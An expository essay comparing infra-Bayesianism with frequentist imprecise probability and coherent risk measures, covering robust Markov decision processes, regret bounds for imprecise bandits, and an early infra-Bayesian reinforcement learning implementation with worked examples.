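If a set is a claim about the world, it would help to know what makes it true. For a single distribution, frequentists answer that a probability is the limit of a relative frequency. Kosoy points out that real frequencies may not converge, and says that infra-Bayesianism arguably solves this by replacing the limit with the convex hull of all the limit points.

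*Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) develops this idea in detail, building on work by Victor Ivanenko. It starts with a fixed sequence of outcomes and assumes no probabilities. One example is the sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The share of 1s approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of 1s and 1/3 at the ends of the runs of 0s, so it never settles. Its limit points are all the numbers from 1/3 to 2/3.

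The average of a payoff f over the first n outcomes is the expectation of f under the frequencies observed so far. When X is finite, the limit points of the averages are the expectations of f under the limit points of the frequencies. The lowest of these expectations is a crisp lower expectation h(f), and for any ε > 0 the average eventually stays above h(f) − ε. Replacing the set of limit frequencies with its convex hull leaves h unchanged, so Kosoy's proposal gives the same functional.

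Fröhlich and colleagues also prove the converse, that every coherent risk measure on a finite X comes from some sequence. They construct the sequence by making its frequencies travel around the boundary of the set forever. For Ellsberg's urn, the share of red would settle at 1/3 while the share of black would keep swinging between 0 and 2/3.

On this account, even someone who knew the entire sequence would find no single distribution for its long-run frequencies, so the set doesn't represent a lack of knowledge. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) contrasts this with the more common view that a true distribution exists and that knowing it would make the set unnecessary.

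They also show that limit points can leave out much of the variation in the data. One of their examples uses two coins, with probabilities of heads 1/3 and 2/3. The flips come in blocks, each twice as long as the last, with the 1/3 coin used for the first half of each block and the 2/3 coin for the second. The overall share of heads is close to 1/2 at the end of a block and close to 4/9 halfway through it. The limit points of this share run only from 4/9 to 1/2, although no flip has a probability of heads in that range.

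Someone who trades bets at prices based on that range will lose to an opponent who knows the pattern. The opponent buys bets on heads for 1/2 when the probability of heads is 2/3, and sells them for 4/9 when it is 1/3. So the convex hull of the limit points is correct for someone who makes the same bet on every flip, but it can be false for individual flips. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis about individual flips would need the range from 1/3 to 2/3, or a description of the pattern.

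### Testing a set against data

Data can refute a claim about each draw. If the probability of success on every draw, given the earlier ones, is between 0.4 and 0.5, then by the bound from the previous section, the chance of at least 60% successes in 10,000 draws is at most about 0.5%, whatever the adversary does.

Limit points are harder to test, because any finite beginning of a sequence is compatible with any limit points. Peter Walley and Terrence Fine proposed estimating the lowest limit point by the lowest running average in a window, for example from draw √n to draw n. In *Data Models*, Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for every choice of window that moves to infinity, the estimate never settles on some sequences. The average can change so slowly that it is nearly constant across the window. They conjecture that no reasonable estimator avoids this problem, but consider it less important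 than having learning methods that perform well when frequencies are unstable.

Another way to test a set is to score it as a forecast. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster reporting a single distribution gets the best expected score only by reporting the true one. Several authors have proved that no deterministic scoring rule is strictly proper for sets. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes a framework for scoring sets despite these results.

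Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a forecast set by the decisions it leads to. An agent takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the forecast set, and the score is that action's worst expected loss over the set of distributions the data come from. Reporting the data's set therefore never scores worse than reporting anything else. But for any one decision problem, there are sets for which reporting some single distribution scores just as well.

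Sometimes only a set will do. Suppose the probability of a 1 varies between 0.4 and 0.6, and an agent must bet 1 on either side at even odds or pay 0.05 to decline. With the set as its forecast, the agent declines and loses 0.05, since either bet has a worst-case expected loss of 0.2. Any single probability makes at least one of the bets look no worse than fair, so the agent bets and risks the expected loss of 0.2. (If the agent could flip a fair coin to choose a side, its expected loss would be 0 and the advantage of the set would disappear.)

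Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the forecast with the best score can still understate the loss the agent should expect. They also prove that a forecast set does strictly worse than the data's own set in some decision problem if the two sets have different closed convex hulls.

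## What can each theory offer a learning agent?

A forecaster only has to report a set of distributions, but an agent also has to act on that set, and its actions affect what it sees next. Research on risk measures offers methods for planning against a set the agent already has, while infra-Bayesian research offers guarantees for an agent that has to learn from experience which set applies.

### Risk and robustness in one equation

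Reinforcement learning usually describes the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, and the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal is to find a policy with a high expected total reward, where every step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1.

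A risk-averse agent may know these probabilities and apply a coherent risk measure at every step. A robust agent has a set C(s, a) of possible distributions for the next state and maximises its worst-case return. The two agents solve the same problem. Let V(s) be the best value the agent can secure from state s, and let h be the lower expectation over next states after action a. Taking a yields the reward now and the discounted value of the next state later, so

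V(s) = max over a of h(r(s, a) + γV).

Cash-additivity takes the reward out of h, positive homogeneity takes out γ, and the representation theorem turns h into a worst case:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · min of μ(V) over μ in C(s, a)].

This is the one-step Bellman equation of a robust Markov decision process. The adversary chooses separately for each state and action, so the set is rectangular. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) derives cases of the equivalence for general state spaces. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) bases the connection on the same representation theorem. For expected shortfall at level τ, C(s, a) contains every distribution whose density relative to the known transition probabilities is at most 1/τ.

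Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, breaks down with probability 0.1 per step, and earns nothing once broken. The owner can instead service it at every step, which lowers the reward to 0.5 but prevents breakdowns. With discount factor γ = 0.9, constant servicing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the worst-case probability of a breakdown is p, running the machine without service is worth V, where V = 1 + 0.9(1 − p)V.

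| Level τ | Worst-case p | Value of running | Value of servicing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 5 | Run |
| 3/4 | 0.133 | 4.55 | 5 | Service |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 3.57 | 5 | Service |

An owner who uses ordinary expectations but knows only that p lies between 0 and 0.2 gets the same values as in the last row. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates these two sources of caution, using one parameter for the tail of outcomes and another for the set of models, and argues that safety requires both.

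The agent can solve the Bellman equation by value iteration, which starts from any guess for V and repeatedly substitutes it into the right-hand side. If two guesses differ by at most d, the results differ by at most γd, because h is Lipschitz with constant 1. The guesses therefore converge to the only solution. The argument also works for cash-additive infradistributions with penalties, as long as γ stays inside h. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) studies such "soft" versions of the problem.

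For an infradistribution with masses up to L, each substitution multiplies the gap by up to γL. The belief about the Ellsberg urn after updating on "not yellow", with g = 0, has masses up to 3. If every step used a belief with masses up to 3, the argument would guarantee convergence only for γ below 1/3.

Robust planning can also handle some non-rectangular sets. In a model that Grand-Clément calls "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", the adversary can depart from the normal transition probabilities only a limited number of times. The planner adds the number of past departures to the state, and the Bellman equation applies again. Suppose the adversary can raise the machine's breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.2 for only one step. Running the machine is then worth 4.79 before the rise and 5.26 after it, so the owner services the machine until the rise has happened. An infra-Bayesian planner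 could use the same method for some non-rectangular beliefs, but only if the agent can observe when the adversary departs from the normal probabilities.

### What the agent can learn from samples

A risk-averse agent can apply its measure at every step, as above (the "dynamic" objective), or only once, to the total reward (the "static" objective). The best policy for the static objective may depend on the whole history, while the dynamic objective has a best policy that depends only on the current state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) describes the dynamic objective as more cautious because it keeps the agent away from catastrophic states at every step. The dynamic value can still be higher than the static one. At level 1/2, for example, running the machine is worth 3.57 under the dynamic objective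 and 2.90 under the static one.

When there are too many states for a table of values, an agent can give its policy adjustable parameters and move them along the policy gradient, the direction that raises the value most steeply. For a dynamic coherent measure, the agent can find the worst-case transition probabilities for its current policy and compute the ordinary gradient as if they were the true ones. A small change in the policy also shifts the worst case, but if the worst case is unique, that shift has no first-order effect on the minimum. At level 1/2, the owner of the machine would simulate it with a breakdown probability of 0.2.

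Deng and colleagues credit Tamar and colleagues with deriving policy gradients for both static and dynamic coherent measures in 2015. They also report Huang and colleagues' 2021 proof that, for dynamic measures, a policy whose gradient is zero isn't guaranteed to be the best one, so the method can stop at a worse policy.

Deng and colleagues themselves study how much data a dynamic expected-shortfall agent needs. Their agent has a simulator that draws a next state for any state and action. It estimates the transition probabilities by frequencies and then uses value iteration. With S states and A actions, it gets within ε of the best value after a number of samples of order

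SA / ((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²),

ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than order (1 − γτ)SA / ((1 − γ)⁴τε²). When τ is at least γ, a sharper upper bound, SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²), matches the bound for agents that aren't risk-averse. For small τ, a gap of order 1/τ remains between the upper and lower bounds.

Du and colleagues proved bounds in 2022 for an agent without a simulator, which has to reach a state before it can learn about it. In that setting the dependence on τ is exponential in the length of an episode, because the states that matter most to a cautious agent can be ones it rarely visits. For episodes of about 10 steps and τ = 1/2, the upper bound contains a factor of 2¹¹ = 2,048, compared with 4 in the simulator bound. Their lower bound contains 2⁹ = 512, so better analysis alone can't remove the exponential growth.

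*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) studies regret under the static objective. Regret is the reward a learner loses by not knowing the environment from the start. The paper also cites earlier regret bounds for Lipschitz dynamic risk measures.

### Learning which set applies

In all this work on risk, the agent knows how to build the set from the transition probabilities. Once it has estimated them, expected shortfall determines the set. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), research on robust reinforcement learning usually makes a similar assumption, that the set is a ball around a central model and the training data come from that model. This assumption suits a robot that trains in a good simulator and then works in a slightly different world.

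An infra-Bayesian learner gets its data from the adversary and doesn't know the set in advance. Suppose it can choose between two slot machines with payoffs between 0 and 1. It knows that one machine's expected payoff may vary from round to round but is always at least 0.6. It doesn't know which machine this is, and it knows nothing about the other. An agent that optimised for the worst case across all the possibilities could guarantee an average of only 0.3 per round, by flipping a coin to choose a machine.

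A learner can do much better over 10,000 rounds. It plays the first machine until its total winnings are 200 less than an average of 0.6 per round would have given, then switches to the second for good. If the first machine is the reliable one, the chance of a mistaken switch is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. If the second machine is the reliable one, the learner falls only about 200 short before switching, which is 0.02 per round over the 10,000 rounds. Either way, its expected average is at least about 0.58. The learner doesn't need to estimate how the payoffs vary, and it may never find out whether the other machine was better.

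The infra-Bayesian definition of regret allows for this. In Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a hypothesis H assigns to each action x (an "arm" of the bandit) a closed convex set H(x) of distributions over outcomes. In each round, the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution in that arm's set, and the learner sees the outcome and collects the reward. The adversary can respond to the chosen arm and to everything that has happened so far. The regret over T rounds is

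T · max over x of [lowest expected reward over H(x)] − expected total reward,

for the true H and the worst adversary. The learner competes with an agent that knew the true set but not the adversary's choices.

This benchmark is weaker than the one for adversarial bandits, which is the best single arm in hindsight. If an arm guarantees 0.4 but happens to yield 0.9, a learner that earns 0.4 from another arm has no regret. The weaker benchmark makes harder problems learnable. Tian and colleagues found robust processes with several steps in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

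### The infra-Bayesian regret bounds

In one of Kosoy's examples, a learner sets the traffic lights in a small city. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed expected number of leisure trips a day, but split them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The learner doesn't know the expected total, so each hypothesis specifies a value for it and leaves the split to the adversary. An ordinary stochastic bandit would need a fixed distribution for the traffic, and a linear adversarial bandit would need the reward to vary regularly with the settings, even though drivers might suddenly change their habits.

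The main theorem covers hypotheses that, like this one, impose linear equations on the expected outcome. With d dimensions for the hypotheses, k dimensions for the equations and rewards in a range of width C, Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order

(R/sine) · d² · k^(5/6) · √T + d²C,

ignoring logarithms. R measures the size of the hypotheses' parameters. The "sine" measures how sharply the solutions of the equations cut through the boundary of the outcome space. If they almost graze it, a small error in the equations can change the allowed outcomes a lot. The number of arms doesn't appear and can be infinite. If different hypotheses are separated by a positive gap, in a sense Kosoy defines, the regret grows only like log T.

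The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out enough alternatives. If the arm keeps yielding the reward that the hypothesis guarantees, the learner has little regret even if the hypothesis is false.

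Equations are much easier to learn than inequalities. Kosoy showed that regret can grow at least like T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)) for a family of hypotheses that each impose one inequality in D dimensions. In 100 dimensions the exponent is about 0.98, so the learner hardly improves with experience.

Appel and Kosoy developed a general theory that also covers several-step problems, by treating a policy for a whole episode as one action. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient of Dylan Foster and colleagues. The coefficient dec(ε) is roughly the largest regret that remains possible among models that the learner can't tell apart from its current estimate to within ε. Their bound is

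regret ≤ 2T · dec(√(β/T)) + ω + 2Tδ,

where β limits the total prediction error, ω limits how much the learner overestimates its rewards, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and β grows only logarithmically, the first term is of order √T, up to logarithms.

Accurate predictions can be far too optimistic when hypotheses are sets of distributions, which can't happen with ordinary distributions. Suppose it is true that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so it has no error by that standard, but it is too high. Appel and Kosoy's estimator resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions contradict it, and a separate pessimistic bettor profits when the predictions are too high. The estimator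 sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never grows, which limits both kinds of error.

For Kosoy's linear bandits, the new bound replaces d² with d. For robust Markov decision processes with H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), when the total reward per episode is suitably bounded. Tian and colleagues' earlier bound grows as T^(2/3) but depends less on the number of states. If we ignore constants and logarithms and put both bounds on the same reward scale, the new bound is lower only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions.

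Neither Kosoy's thesis nor the general theory guarantees that a learner can do the calculations in reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first such guarantee for this kind of bandit. The arms and mean outcomes lie in balls, and the hypotheses are again linear equations. The learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order T^(2/3) using fixed blocks of rounds, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

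The improvement replaces a set with a penalty. The T^(2/3) learner scores each arm by its lowest reward over the mean outcomes that fit its data. The √T learner considers every mean outcome y and uses

min over y of [r(x, y) + λ · misfit(x, y)],

where the misfit is larger for outcomes further from what the learner has seen. This is the step from a coherent to a convex risk measure, and here it lets the learner end a block as soon as the outcomes become surprising.

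Small extensions make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. One replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural choice when hypotheses restrict the probabilities of finitely many outcomes. With a simplex, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where planning is easy but learning is still hard. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits work when there are only a few arms, so the new methods matter mainly when there are very many arms.

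All these guarantees assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple counterexample for when it can't. In one environment, choosing a on the first move leads to permanent success and choosing b leads to permanent failure, and in another the reverse holds. No policy can have low regret in both. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to act when such traps are possible.

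### Environments that respond to the policy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one. A predictor has already put money in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box ("one-boxing"). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing.

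An ordinary robust model could include both a full and an empty opaque box in its set. But if the set doesn't depend on the policy, taking both boxes always pays $1 more, so the robust agent takes both. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns an infradistribution to each policy and picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. If the predictor is right with probability q, one-boxing yields 10q and taking both boxes yields 1 + 10(1 − q), so one-boxing is better when q exceeds 0.55. At q = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $9 and taking both boxes is worth $2.

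The work on risk has a partial counterpart. Bäuerle and Glauner treat the robust problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent moves first and nature responds, so nature's choice can depend on the agent's. But the set nature chooses from depends only on the state and the action. The definition of a coherent risk measure allows a different measure for each policy, and in a problem with one decision the agent could compare the policies using their respective measures. With several decisions, the one-step Bellman equation no longer applies, because what the agent would do in one state can change the probabilities in another.

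### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues also built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of extremal minimal points, the corners of its set of minimal a-measures. As in the Ellsberg urn, the corners alone determine every worst-case value, and updating never creates new ones. But combining hypotheses can require many more corners. A weighted mixture of 10 hypotheses with 2 corners each can need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

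With only one a-measure, the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian one. In four two-armed bandit problems, its choices and regret matched those of a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, it chose the better policy at every predictor accuracy tested. The Newcomb result confirms that the program evaluates policies correctly, but it doesn't test learning or worst-case reasoning, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues note that an agent following evidential decision theory, which treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, would also take only one box.

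In another bandit, the success probability lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4. This agent can fall behind the first arm by at most 0.3 per step, while an agent that always chose the first arm could fall behind the second by 0.5. Each Bayesian baseline was certain of one combination of extreme probabilities, so some chose the first arm. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

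The most informative experiment used two arms with success probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent took the worst case over risky and safe worlds, but assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better. The Bayesian agents instead assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The table shows the agents that always chose the arm with the highest estimated value.

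| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it, barely helped the misinformed Bayesian agent, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

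The regret figures correspond to 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. A Bayesian agent that assigns probability q to a risky world values the better arm at 0.7 − 10q and the other arm at 0.3, so it avoids the better arm when q is above 4%. A prior of 5% would have made it cautious, so the large difference in the table depends on a prior that was both wrong and below this threshold. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a prior on the risky world to be cautious, but when almost all worlds were safe, it typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

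The experiments compared the infra-Bayesian agent only with Bayesian ones. Adding an agent that uses expected shortfall, or one that applies Bayes' rule to each member of a set, would have shown whether the advantage comes from a-measures and their update rule or from caution in general. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiments don't demonstrate the √T regret that Kosoy and Appel proved possible. Aryal and colleagues are working on problems with several steps, where keeping track of ruled-out outcomes should matter more.
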